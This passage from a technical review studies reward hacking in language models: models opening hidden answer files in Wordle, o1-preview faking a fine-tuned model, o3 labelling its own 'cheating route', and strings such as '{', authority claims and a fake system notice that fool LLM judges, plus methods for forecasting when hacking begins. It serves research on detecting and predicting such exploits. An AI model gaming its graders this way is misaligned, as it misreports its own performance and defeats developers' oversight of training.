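Here p₀ is the chance of producing the exploit by accident, s is the share of responses in which the model looks for a flaw, and f is the chance that such a search leads to the exploit. If a request to look for exploits raises s to one, f is about 0.35 for both models. Without the request, s would be about 0.7 for GPT-OSS 20B and below 0.15 for Qwen 3 32B. Two models equally good at finding exploits can thus differ at least fivefold in how often they find them without being asked to look.

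### Searching during a task

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, studied how finished models search for a simpler kind of exploit. The models played Wordle, a game of guessing a secret five-letter word, with access to a simulated file system that had the answer hidden in one file. A program recorded whether they opened that file. Each model played 20 series of ten games and could remember the earlier games in a series.

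GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before their first hack. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again in later games. One explanation is that the model had already found where the answer was, which is simpler than Roth and colleagues' description of the behaviour as "addictive". Some series of games may also have been more prone to hacking from the start, which would produce the same pattern.

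One success was nearly enough for the exploit to take over, so k in the earlier analysis was close to one. But the cause was memory, since the models' weights did not change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each response starts without any memory of the others, so only weight updates can carry a discovery forward.

Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 did not hack in any of their 20 series with the hidden file. In a related experiment, both models opened the file every time the prompt said where it was, but never when they had to look for it. They were evidently willing to use the answer but did not search for it. However, when the game's own code contained a bug, they exploited it in 50% and 40% of series respectively, above the average for the twelve models tested.

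Whether a model searches for exploits also depends on how hard the problem is. Hack rates generally rose as Roth and colleagues made the games harder, for example by allowing two guesses in Wordle instead of six. A model can usually win honestly with six guesses, so it has much less to gain from searching for an exploit than it does with two.

### Do models look for exploits on purpose?

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay on models from 2024 and 2025, makes the strongest version of the objection. It argues that older systems found exploits by accident, while recent ones often reason about how they are evaluated and then cheat on purpose. In one example, OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. After several failures, it copied the existing model and added random noise to make it look fine-tuned. In another,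 OpenAI's o3 called its own method a "cheating route" in a code comment.

The essay suggests that reinforcement learning itself may be responsible. Training rewards persistence and unusual solutions, which help a model do honest work but also find flaws. If some training tasks are exploitable, a model may also learn to cheat on those and then do the same on others. As it became more capable, it could then carry out exploits that were previously too difficult.

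Later work supports parts of this account. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) finds that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which received more reinforcement learning than the related model DeepSeek-V3, has a substantially higher hack rate on the same tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that several leading models have reasoned explicitly during training about what their grader would reward, without special prompting.

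Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 hard repair tasks from large software projects in an environment sealed so that they could not obtain the official fix. Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and more models tended to do so on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, Gui's baseline, did not look for it. Gui believes the other models learned this shortcut during earlier training in environments that leaked the answer. That would explain why they searched for a fix they could not obtain, but Gui did not train any models to test the idea.

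Exploit attempts can still be rare in long, realistic work. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of extended engineering tasks, found them in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. The model with the highest rate, 5.3%, ranked in the middle for performance, so better models don't necessarily search more. GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat", but in unfamiliar environments Yudelson and Ivanov's trained models tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop.

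Most of this evidence comes from finished models that already tended to search for exploits when researchers tested them. If training on exploitable tasks created that tendency, something else must have produced the first rewarded exploits. Deliberate search would then be partly the result of a lucky discovery in a previous run or a previous model.

### What search does to the waiting time

Even occasional search greatly raises the hazard. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, the mean wait is about 3,900 steps. If the policy also looks for flaws in one response out of 10,000, and 35% of those searches succeed, the mean wait drops to about 110 steps.

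Greater capability should raise f, because a better programmer finds more bugs. Its effect on s is less clear, because a more capable model can solve more problems honestly and models seem to search mostly when they are stuck. The hazard may therefore decrease on tasks the model has mastered and increase on tasks slightly too hard for it. A rewarded exploit also tends to spread most easily on those harder tasks.

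Search also makes discoveries depend on one another, because a tendency to look for flaws raises the discovery rate of many loopholes at once, on every prompt where the model gets stuck. Khalifa and colleagues found that training in the number game changed how models behaved on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had overwritten the test in the number game but hard-coded answers on HumanEval, so it had learned more than one specific exploit.

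Runs with different random seeds can diverge for the same reason. Suppose that in half of all runs, the model begins early in training to look for flaws during 1% of its responses, while in the other half it never does. With f at 35%, a searching run finds the exploit after one or two steps on average, while a run without search has only a 7% chance of finding it in 300 steps. About 54% of runs discover the exploit within 300 steps, the same share as if every run had a propensity of one in 100,000, but almost all the discoveries come soon after the search begins instead of being spread over the whole run. A developer would be unsure whether a run would hack, but could predict quite well when it would once it was clear that the model had started to search.

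### Exploits passed from one model to the next

The hacks in Khalifa and colleagues' data came from a stronger model. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, and if they keep every response that earns the proxy reward, they keep the successful exploits too. Published descriptions of hacks could have a similar effect. Golechha and colleagues point out that such documents could easily enter a model's pretraining data and may already have done so.

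A model is more likely to have an exploit if it can get it from earlier models. Suppose each model has a 7% chance of discovering an exploit during its own training. If nothing passes between models, the fifth model also has a 7% chance of having it. If one discovery is enough to give all later models the exploit, the chance is 30% for the fifth model and 52% for the tenth.

The date of onset depends much less on luck for a model that inherits the exploit. The table below is based on the assumption that each step has 256 responses and that the exploit always takes 80 steps to spread after its first reward.

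| Propensity at the start | Discovery, 5th to 95th percentile (steps) | Onset, 5th to 95th percentile (steps) | Ratio of latest to earliest onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 200 to 11,700 | 280 to 11,780 | 42 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 to 1,170 | 100 to 1,250 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 to 117 | 82 to 197 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 12 | 81 to 92 | 1.1 |

Onset becomes easier to forecast as the propensity rises, because the time the exploit takes to spread soon exceeds the wait for its discovery. Real runs would vary more than the last two rows suggest, since the time to spread also depends on the training recipe and on chance. Deng and colleagues found that onset as a whole depends on both.

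Prior knowledge can make hacking start earlier, but it can also make hacking easier to forecast if the developer knows what the model has learned. A developer who found 190 hacks in the fine-tuning data could expect early hacking and guess which exploit would appear, while one who hadn't checked the data would only see hacking begin earlier than expected. Even the developer who found the hacks would have to test the particular model, since Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same examples and hardly hacked.

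Deliberate search helps less with forecasting when nobody knows what the loophole is. A model that looks for flaws in 1% of responses will find an easy one almost at once, but a flaw that only one search in 100,000 uncovers still takes about 39,000 steps to find on average. Search means that luck no longer determines when the model finds many exploits, but it also lets the model find some it would never have found by accident, and the timing of those discoveries does depend on luck.

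## Predicting the first exploit from samples taken before training

If the waiting-time model is right, the exploit with the highest exposure should usually be the first to take hold. A developer can measure exposure before training by sampling the starting policy and by showing worthless answers to the judge. Lyu and colleagues did both, recorded their predictions, and then trained the policy to test them. This is probably the most direct test of exposure so far, but all the exploits that took hold were far too common for their discovery to depend on luck.

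### The audit

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. A second language model compared each answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics. The study covered 14 patterns of this kind, including:

- a lone "{"
- the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them
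- an authority claim ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct.")
- a promised proof ("Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems")
- a fake system notice telling the grader to approve.

A program counted a response as one of these patterns only if the pattern made up most of it, so an answer with real mathematical work never counted. Two people labelled 150 responses by hand, and the program's labels were right for all 150.

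The researchers chose one string for each pattern and measured how often seven judges accepted it as the answer to 471 problems. They tested exact strings because a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for the whole pattern.

This detail may explain why only one of two judges was hacked in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to check answers, then trained one policy against this judge and another against the original model. Only the first policy learned to hack its reward, although the two judges accepted empty symbols at similar rates, 29.5% and 23.6%. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policies were too weak to exploit the original model's flaws. But in the later audit, the fine-tuned judge accepted the string "{" on 63% of problems and the original model on only 13%. The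 two judges may have differed mainly on a string that the policy happened to use.

To estimate propensity, Lyu and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 250 problems from the starting policy, a total of 4,000, or about 5% of the responses in one training run. In one case, the authority claim appeared in 2.13% of the samples, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. With 256 responses per step, its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3 rewarded exploits per step.

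### Planting the patterns at three doses

Without fine-tuning, the policy almost never produced any of the 14 patterns, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. They divided the patterns into three groups. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on its group. The researchers rotated these shares across three random seeds, so each pattern received each share once.

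The rotation separates the two factors in exposure. Without it, a judge might readily accept a format that the policy also tends to use, which would make it unclear which factor caused the hacking. Here a judge's acceptance of "{" was the same for all three seeds, while the dose varied more than tenfold.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four of them covered every combination of four judges, three seeds, and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine more used the hard problems with three other judges, which were held back to test whether the results would carry over. The last three were controls without planted patterns. The untrained policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times. The 33 runs with planted patterns started from only three policies, so they provide less evidence than 33 independent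 runs would.

### Which pattern came first

Hacking reached onset, defined as a rise of five percentage points at two successive evaluations, in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to reach onset was the one with the highest exposure. The table compares exposure with each of its two factors. The table's third column covers six later runs with only two planted patterns, which Lyu and colleagues designed so that exposure and one of its factors would rank the two patterns differently.

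| Predictor | Correct in the 12 main runs with onset | Correct in the six two-pattern runs | Chance of ranking an exploited pattern above an unexploited one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Judge's acceptance alone | 6 | 2 | 93.7% |
| Policy's propensity alone | 2 | 4 | 84.7% |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first exploit was neither the pattern the judge accepted most often (acceptance) nor the one the policy produced most often (propensity). The comparison between exposure and acceptance rests on the six main runs where their predictions differed. If the two were equally good predictors, one would beat the other in all six about 3% of the time. When starting policies are counted instead of runs, and the two-pattern runs are included, exposure predicted the first exploit correctly for all nine policies, acceptance for two and propensity for four.

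The last column, which covers the 24 runs with the first four judges, shows a smaller advantage. Acceptance alone separated most of the harmful patterns from the harmless ones, because the policy can't gain reward from a string the judge rejects. Propensity mattered more for predicting which flaw the policy would exploit first when a judge had several serious ones.

The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a worse predictor than guessing, scoring 37.9% against 50%. For example, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but on the hard problems policies exploited it in all three seeds and the original in only one. That was also the only seed in which a pattern's exposure under the original judge exceeded 1.92, the lowest exposure at which any pattern reached onset in the main runs.

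On the hard problems, hacking began in 12 of the 13 runs whose highest exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the eight runs below that level. The level was set using the runs with the first four judges, so the nine runs with the other three are a fairer test. It correctly predicted whether hacking would begin in eight of those nine. In the ninth, hacking never began, although the highest exposure was 2.74.

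The results do not show that multiplying the two factors is exactly the right rule. Weighting propensity anywhere from 0.46 to 1.66 times as much as acceptance, on a logarithmic scale, also ranks the first exploit highest in all 12 runs. The evidence that a higher dose causes hacking is suggestive but weaker. Of the 112 combinations of run and pattern tested at each dose, none reached onset at the lowest dose, two did at the middle dose and seven did at the highest. Randomly assigning the doses would produce a result this extreme 5.6% of the time.

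### How well exposure predicts the date

Among the 12 first exploits, the relation between exposure x and the step of onset t was

t ≈ 281 / x^1.03.

Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to onset, from about step 138 at an exposure of 2 to about step 67 at an exposure of 4. This would be expected if every exploit had to be rewarded a similar number of times before onset, since an exploit with twice the exposure is rewarded twice as often.

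The actual number of rewards before onset ranged from 234 to 804, including the two patterns that reached onset second in their runs. Training rewarded the 12 first exploits at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial exposure, because it made them more common before they reached the threshold.

The researchers also used this relation to calculate a 90% window for each later prediction. Each window runs from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it, so its latest step is about 3.5 times its earliest. That ratio would be 58 if the exploit depended on a single lucky draw with a constant hazard. If every exploit needed exactly 300 rewards at a steady rate, the 1/√k rule would give a ratio of only 1.2. Most of the uncertainty therefore probably came from differences in how many rewards a pattern needed, and little from luck in collecting them.

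The constant 281 depends on the training recipe. All these runs used the same learning rate, batch size and kind of policy. Deng and colleagues found that the initial hack rate alone did not determine onset across recipes that differed in such settings. A developer with another recipe would need to fit a new constant to a few runs in which hacking occurred.

The relation may also fail for rarer patterns. It predicts onset by step 300 for any exposure above 0.94, but no pattern below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs. The fit leaves out runs that did not reach onset within 300 steps, so it probably overstates the risk at low exposures.

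### Why only the hard problems led to hacking

All 14 onsets in the main runs occurred on hard problems. On the easy ones, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold. The judges were equally strict on both sets, accepting 14.7% of the planted patterns on each, but competition from correct answers gave an accepted exploit much less advantage on the easy problems.

Exposure ignores this competition because it counts rewards without asking how unusual they are. Lyu and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected-advantage score,

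p(a − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀)),

where p is the pattern's propensity, a is the judge's acceptance of it, and q₀ is the share of all the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. The score is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than an average response.

For example, one judge accepted the authority claim 61% of the time. If the judge accepts 22% of all responses, as on the hard problems, each authority claim has an expected advantage of +0.94. If it accepts 64%, as on the easy problems, the expected advantage is −0.06, and training makes authority claims slightly less common even though the judge accepts most of them.

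This score raised the chance of ranking an exploited pattern above an unexploited one from 97.4% to 99.3%, mainly because it gave low scores to patterns on the easy problems. In every main and two-pattern run with hacking, the score and exposure ranked the same patterns first, so competition with honest answers affected whether hacking began more than it affected which pattern came first.

The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections. The gap in advantage remained when the researchers looked only at problems from one collection, but they didn't train policies on that collection alone. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't fully explain the gap either. Without that division, an accepted exploit would still have a little over twice as much advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

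### Ten runs with predictions fixed in advance

The researchers derived the timing relation from the main runs, so they tested it on four new ones. Each repeated an earlier run with one pattern masked, meaning that a program rejected that pattern whatever the judge decided. This imitates a developer patching a loophole.

Two runs masked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and two masked the pattern that had come first in the original run. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, and acceptance predicted it in none. Masking the most accepted pattern did not change which exploit came first. Masking the original first exploit delayed hacking by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, after which the model adopted a different pattern. Patching one loophole therefore helps little if another has nearly the same exposure.

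In the run where their prediction failed, Lyu and colleagues had expected the fake system notice to come first, but the authority claim did, despite having only the third-highest exposure. The judge accepted the notice on 30% of problems, barely above the 26% acceptance rate for all the policy's responses.

The other six runs had only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, compared with about a quarter in the main runs. In each pair, the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often.

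| Judge and random seed | Planted patterns | Exposures | Predicted onset (90% window) | First onset | Second onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 0 | Authority claim; promised proof | 3.33; 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | Authority claim, step 60 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1 | Authority claim; promised proof | 3.37; 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | Authority claim, step 50 | Promised proof, step 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0 | "{"; "Thought process:" | 4.33; 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 50 |
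| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 | "{"; "Thought process:" | 4.55; 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 0 | Promised proof; system notice | 3.23; 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | Promised proof, step 60 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1 | Promised proof; system notice | 3.66; 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | Promised proof, step 50 | – |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. However, the researchers trained a starting policy only if its highest exposure was at least 2.5 and was also at least 1.3 times the next highest. They also dropped one pair of patterns before training because sampling error could easily have reversed the prediction. The runs therefore provide little evidence about how well exposure predicts the first exploit when the two highest exposures are close.

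Hacking began within the 90% window in all nine of the masked and two-pattern runs where the prediction of the first exploit was correct. Perfectly calibrated windows would contain all nine onsets about 39% of the time. But in the two-pattern runs, hacking always began early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. If early and late errors were equally likely, all six errors would fall in the same direction about 3% of the time.

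The exploits in these runs needed about as many rewards as before, between 378 and 670, but received them faster, at 2.1 to 3.4 times their initial exposure. This may be because they had one planted rival instead of 13. With fewer planted strings in the fine-tuning data, the forecast put the start of exploitation too late. The error might be even larger for a policy with no planted strings, and a developer who relied on the forecast would intervene too late.

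### Takeover by a second exploit

The first exploit didn't always remain dominant. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other planted pattern reached onset later and had replaced the first by step 300. These later patterns had exposures of 0.89 to 1.46 before training, below the level at which any pattern had taken hold in the main runs. The same thing happened in one masked run, and a second pattern also reached onset in two of the main runs.

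The second pattern had the higher acceptance rate in all six cases, which suggests a simple mechanism. Early in training, most responses fail, so any pattern that the judge accepts fairly often beats the average, and the one that collects rewards fastest spreads first. Once most responses in each group use that pattern, the average acceptance rate approaches the pattern's own rate, so it loses its advantage, while a pattern with a higher acceptance rate still has one.

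Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. When nearly every response is "{", a response of "Thought process:" still has an expected advantage of about +0.4.

A second pattern can take over only if the policy still produces it. In one of the two runs where the authority claim competed with the promised proof, the proof had disappeared from the policy's output, and the authority claim stayed in the lead. The timing of a takeover also varied. "Thought process:" had similar starting exposures with both seeds, but it reached onset 10 steps after "{" with one and 130 steps after it with the other. The first exploit makes competing exploits rarer, so a takeover may depend on chance even when the first onset does not.

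Acceptance may therefore predict the outcome of a long run better than exposure does. A developer who audits only for exposure could correctly predict the first exploit, patch it or tolerate it as minor, and then face a different one.

### What planting left out

The unplanted policy produced the 14 patterns so rarely that their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted them all. That is about 70 times lower than the exposure of any first exploit in the study. Extrapolating the timing relation that far puts onset at around step 11,000. The true figure could be very different, because the experiment didn't test exposures that low and the researchers found that planted strings faded unless the judge accepted them.

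None of the unplanted control runs reached onset within 300 steps, which is consistent with this estimate. All three runs that differed only in having planted patterns reached onset in that time.

Planting raised the leading exposures to about two or more rewarded exploits per step. At two per step, the chance of a reward in the first step is 86%. The choice of judges also made an early reward more likely. The researchers used only held-back judges that accepted at least one string about 10% of the time, and they excluded the newer Qwen3.8-27B because it accepted any given string on at most 1.5% of problems.

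The study therefore could not test the first premise of the argument against forecasting, that a model discovers an exploit by chance, with a small probability in each response. It does show that this premise matters little when exploits are common.

Its results count against the second premise, that a rewarded exploit spreads fast, at least for this policy and its low learning rate. Exploits with an exposure of 2 took over a hundred steps to start spreading rapidly. If one reward had been enough, they would have done so within a few steps.

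The experiment does not contradict the conclusion that nobody can forecast the date of onset from the reward curves, but it makes that conclusion less important. The predictions gave the date to within a factor of about two using 4,000 samples, an audit of the judge and a timing relation fitted to 12 earlier onsets, without any reward curve from the run in question. For rare exploits, a developer would have no measurable propensity and no earlier onsets to fit.

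### The need for a list of known patterns

The audit could find only the patterns on its list, which began with training runs that had already gone wrong. Huang and colleagues supplied 13 of the 14 patterns. They first saw two of these, single symbols and gibberish, when a policy began to use them after about 450 training iterations, and then invented the other 11 as variations. Nobody had planted anything in that policy, so 300 clean steps in an unplanted run with a smaller model offer little reassurance about longer training.

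The remaining pattern came from another failed run, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). After training, 94% of the policy's responses consisted only of "Thought process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of its responses. The team then looked for new exploits by searching 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the known ones. They found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted as the answer to half of a set of school arithmetic problems. Such a search can add to the list of known exploits, but only with phrases similar to those already on it.

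Su (2026), *When the Judge Gets Played*, reports a different kind of exploit. Su trained four models with four mixtures of rewards, using GPT-4o to judge answers to factual questions. In one of the 16 runs, GPT-4o's acceptance rate on a separate set of questions stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then climbed to about 95%. The model had started to add headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections, but it had not learned any facts. In a sample of 150 answers from the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31%, but only 7% contained the correct answer.

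Su then asked GPT-4o to reformat other models' answers without changing their content, and the judge's acceptance rose by 7 to 13 points, so other runs could have exploited the flaw too. Four of the 16 runs used only mathematics rewards, which could not have reinforced the exploit, so one of the 12 remaining runs discovered it. This looks more like a lucky discovery than anything in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. But each combination of model and rewards was run only once, so the combination used in that run could also explain the discovery.

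The 14-pattern audit would have missed this exploit because its list did not include formatting and its program ignored any response that contained a real attempt at an answer. The audit would have produced an equally confident but wrong prediction that the first exploit would be one of the listed patterns.

Even when an exploit pattern is on the list, it can be too rare to measure. EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would produce rare exploits by starting its reasoning with text that leads to them, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, this method gave a rate of three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in 10,000. The method missed most early exploits because they came from ordinary reasoning that never mentioned cheating.

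A developer can find common exploits without the list. An exposure of 1.92 corresponds to about 30 rewarded exploits in 4,000 samples, and a developer who checked every accepted answer in those samples against the truth would find them, whatever form they took. This audit requires a reliable checker or a lot of human reading, and developers often use a language-model judge because they have neither. The audit also becomes less effective as exploits become rarer. If the policy's propensity for an exploit is one in a million, only about one in 250 audits of this size would contain an example.

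## Simulating the distribution of onset times from earlier runs

An audit of the starting policy can often identify which known exploit will take hold first, but forecasting when it will do so also requires a constant that depends on the training recipe. Deng and colleagues simulate training instead of using this constant. Their program, SimHack, learns from finished runs how hacking grows and spreads, then simulates a planned run many times.

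SimHack outputs a distribution of onset times because repeated runs of the same recipe reach onset at different steps, and any single predicted step would be wrong for most of them. A developer can use the distribution to estimate, for example, how likely a run is to be mostly hacking by step 100. The argument against forecasting doesn't rule this out, since SimHack doesn't need a reward curve from the planned run.

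### How the simulator works

The idea comes from research on how individual training examples affect a model. In *Simfluence*, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) simulated a model's loss, a measure of its error, on one test example. Each simulated training step multiplies the loss by one number and adds another, and both numbers depend on the examples used in that step. The order of the examples therefore matters. Suppose one example halves the loss and another lowers it by 20. A loss of 100 falls to 30 if the halving comes first and to 40 if it comes second.

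Deng and colleagues apply the same idea to behaviour. For every training prompt, SimHack keeps the probabilities of a correct response, a hack, and anything else.

1. The recipe determines which prompts come up and how many responses each one gets, normally 16 prompts with 16 responses each.
2. The simulator draws those responses at random. If a prompt's hacking probability is 1%, its 16 responses include at least one hack about 15% of the time.
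3. It weights each response by how its reward compares with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. From the weighted responses, it calculates how the step changes behaviour on all prompts, including those that didn't come up.

SimHack stores the probabilities as log-odds relative to the "anything else" category. The starting log-odds stay fixed, and training adds an offset Δ to them. Leaving out a term that smooths the updates, the rule is

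Δ_{t+1} = (1 + ηA_t)Δ_t + ηb_t,

where η scales with the learning rate, and A_t and b_t are the multiplicative and additive effects of the step. If A_t is zero and b_t is constant, the log-odds rise by the same amount at every step, which gives the S-shaped growth described earlier. A positive A_t makes growth accelerate.

Suppose a prompt starts with 20% correct responses and 0.1% hacks. If training adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a correct response and 4 to those of a hack, the probability of a hack becomes 4.6%. If the increase for hacks reaches 7, the probability becomes 49%.

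The simulator must estimate how each prompt affects all the others. With 992 prompts and two behaviours (correct and hacking), a full table of both kinds of effect would contain about 7.9 million numbers, far too many to estimate from a few runs. SimHack gives each prompt and behaviour short lists of numbers that describe how strongly it influences others and how strongly it responds to them. It fits these numbers to maximize the probability of the behaviour in the reference runs.

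The simulation is random only in which responses the program draws. If a simulated run draws several hacks early by chance, hacking becomes more likely on many prompts, and later steps draw more hacks. Deng and colleagues simulate each recipe 100 times and record when hacks first make up at least half of the responses. If 20 of the 100 simulations have reached that point by step 80, the forecast is a 20% chance of onset by then.

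### A test on eight unseen recipes

The data come from 325 training runs of two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, with 33 combinations of settings. The runs contain over 19.3 million responses and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. In 305 runs the model could overwrite its tests, and in the other 20 it could hard-code the answers to tests that it saw in the prompt.

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same random order of prompts. They then predicted onset for eight recipes with the larger model, without using any of its training runs. They compared these predictions with the forecasts from the split described earlier, which used five real runs of a recipe to predict its other five. SimHack predicted the same held-out runs, and they averaged the results over 100 random splits.

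| Recipe for the 4B model | Median error, SimHack | Median error, five real runs | 20th-percentile loss, SimHack | 20th-percentile loss, five real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| Random order 2 (as in the reference runs) | 13.8% | 27.9% | 15.6% | 10.5% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
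| Hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% | 14.9% | 27.6% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 32 responses per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% | 14.4% | 3.8% |
| 64 responses per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% | 7.9% | 8.3% |

SimHack's median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for the estimate from five real runs. SimHack also ranked the recipes from earliest to latest onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

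Both methods have zero error in the first row, almost certainly because no run with the lower learning rate reached onset, and Deng and colleagues assign the final step to such runs. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. If this recipe ranked last in both the forecasts and the real runs, the rank correlations for the other seven are about 0.78 and 0.50. The simulator still does better, but the forecasts look somewhat less accurate.

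A simulation can predict a recipe's onset better than real runs of that recipe, mainly because five runs are a small sample. Suppose one set of five has a median onset at step 90 and the other at step 110. Using either set to forecast the other gives an error of 20 steps, while a forecast of 100 is off by only 10 for either set. A forecast in the middle of all ten runs would therefore roughly halve the error, and SimHack did about that well. The test could hardly have shown a better result, because even a perfect forecast of the median would miss five noisy runs by some margin.

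How much compute SimHack saves depends on how many recipes a developer wants to compare. Ten reference runs of the small model take about 133 GPU-hours, while each run of the large model takes about 49. Testing eight recipes with five real runs each would take almost 2,000 GPU-hours. However, SimHack also needs the starting probabilities, which Deng and colleagues estimated from 1,024 responses to each prompt, or about a million responses in total. Twenty 200-step training runs generate about as many. Sampling takes less compute than training, and developers can reuse the estimates for every recipe with the same starting policy, but Deng and colleagues don't report how much compute this step took.

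### Why safety decisions need a low percentile

If a developer stopped every run at the median onset, about half of the runs would already be mostly hacking. Stopping at the 20th percentile would reduce this to one run in five, but would also cut short some runs that could have safely continued.

To judge a forecast of this kind, one needs a loss that is lowest on average when the forecast is the 20th percentile. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains that forecasters must know which feature of a distribution they are supposed to report, because different losses reward different answers. For a percentile, the usual choice is the pinball loss. If the forecast is x, the actual onset is t, and the target is the 20th percentile, the loss is

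- 0.2(t − x) if onset comes after the forecast
- 0.8(x − t) if onset comes before it.

A forecast of step 100 therefore has a loss of 8 if hacking begins at step 140 and 32 if it begins at step 60. Moving the forecast one step later adds 0.8 to the loss for every run with an earlier onset and subtracts 0.2 for every run with a later one. These changes cancel out when one fifth of the onsets come earlier, so the 20th percentile minimizes the total loss. A developer who considers forecasting one step too late 19 times as bad as forecasting one step too early should use the 5th percentile instead.

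Deng and colleagues use a variant that compares the simulated 20th percentile with the 20th percentile of the five held-out runs, as a fraction of the held-out value. A forecast that is 10% too late and one that is 40% too early both score 8%. With only five runs, the observed percentile depends almost entirely on the earliest one or two.

On this measure SimHack barely beat the five real runs, at 7.9% against 8.3%. It was better on four recipes and worse on three, and its overall lead came from the recipe that left hack-prone prompts until last. On the other six recipes with onsets, SimHack averaged 8.0% and the five real runs averaged 6.4%. With 32 responses per prompt, SimHack's median was off by 19% and its loss was 14.4%, which suggests that it predicted onset too late. That is more dangerous than predicting onset too early, because a developer relying on the forecast would have trained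 for too long. The evidence for SimHack is therefore weaker for the low percentile than for the median, although the low percentile matters more for safety.

### Runs that end before hacking begins

The final step assigned to a clean run means only that onset had not occurred by that step. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about capped times in medical and other data.

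Capping distorts the mean but not the median, if hacking began in more than half of the runs. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, prove that forecasts of a percentile can still be scored fairly after capping, while forecasts of a mean cannot. But capping also hides differences between forecasts beyond the end of a run, so in a 200-step run, forecasts of step 300 and step 3,000 both count as 200. The zero error for the lower learning rate therefore shows only that SimHack correctly predicted no onset before the end of the run.

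Leaving out the clean runs would be worse. Taggart and colleagues simulated forecasts of when products would fail and scored them only on the 21% of cases that had failed within four months. A forecaster who consistently predicted failure too early beat one who had the same information and used it correctly. Similarly, scoring only the runs that hacked would favour forecasts of early hacking.

A median can also hide a serious risk. Suppose that 45% of runs begin hacking near step 50 and the rest stay clean for all 200 steps. The median is 200, which makes the recipe look safe, but the 20th percentile is about 50. Zhao and colleagues found such divided outcomes when they trained small models with many random seeds. They recommend predicting both how likely a model is to acquire a capability and how well it performs if it does. For reward hacking, that would mean forecasting the share of runs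 that reach onset and the onset times for those that do.

Taggart and colleagues also describe a score for the whole distribution, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(s) be the forecast probability that onset has occurred by step s. The score adds up

(F(s) − 1)² for steps after onset and F(s)² for steps before it,

up to the end of the run. Lower scores are better. For a run with onset at step 100, a forecast that was certain of step 120 scores 20. One that spread its probability evenly from step 60 to step 140 scores about 7. If onset comes at step 60 instead, the scores are 60 and 27.

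Deng and colleagues plot the simulated and real distributions side by side but score only the median and the 20th percentile. A measure such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) would show whether the simulated onsets have the right spread.

### How the training recipe moves onset

In the 325 runs, several common choices by developers also made hacking start earlier or later, even with the same starting policy.

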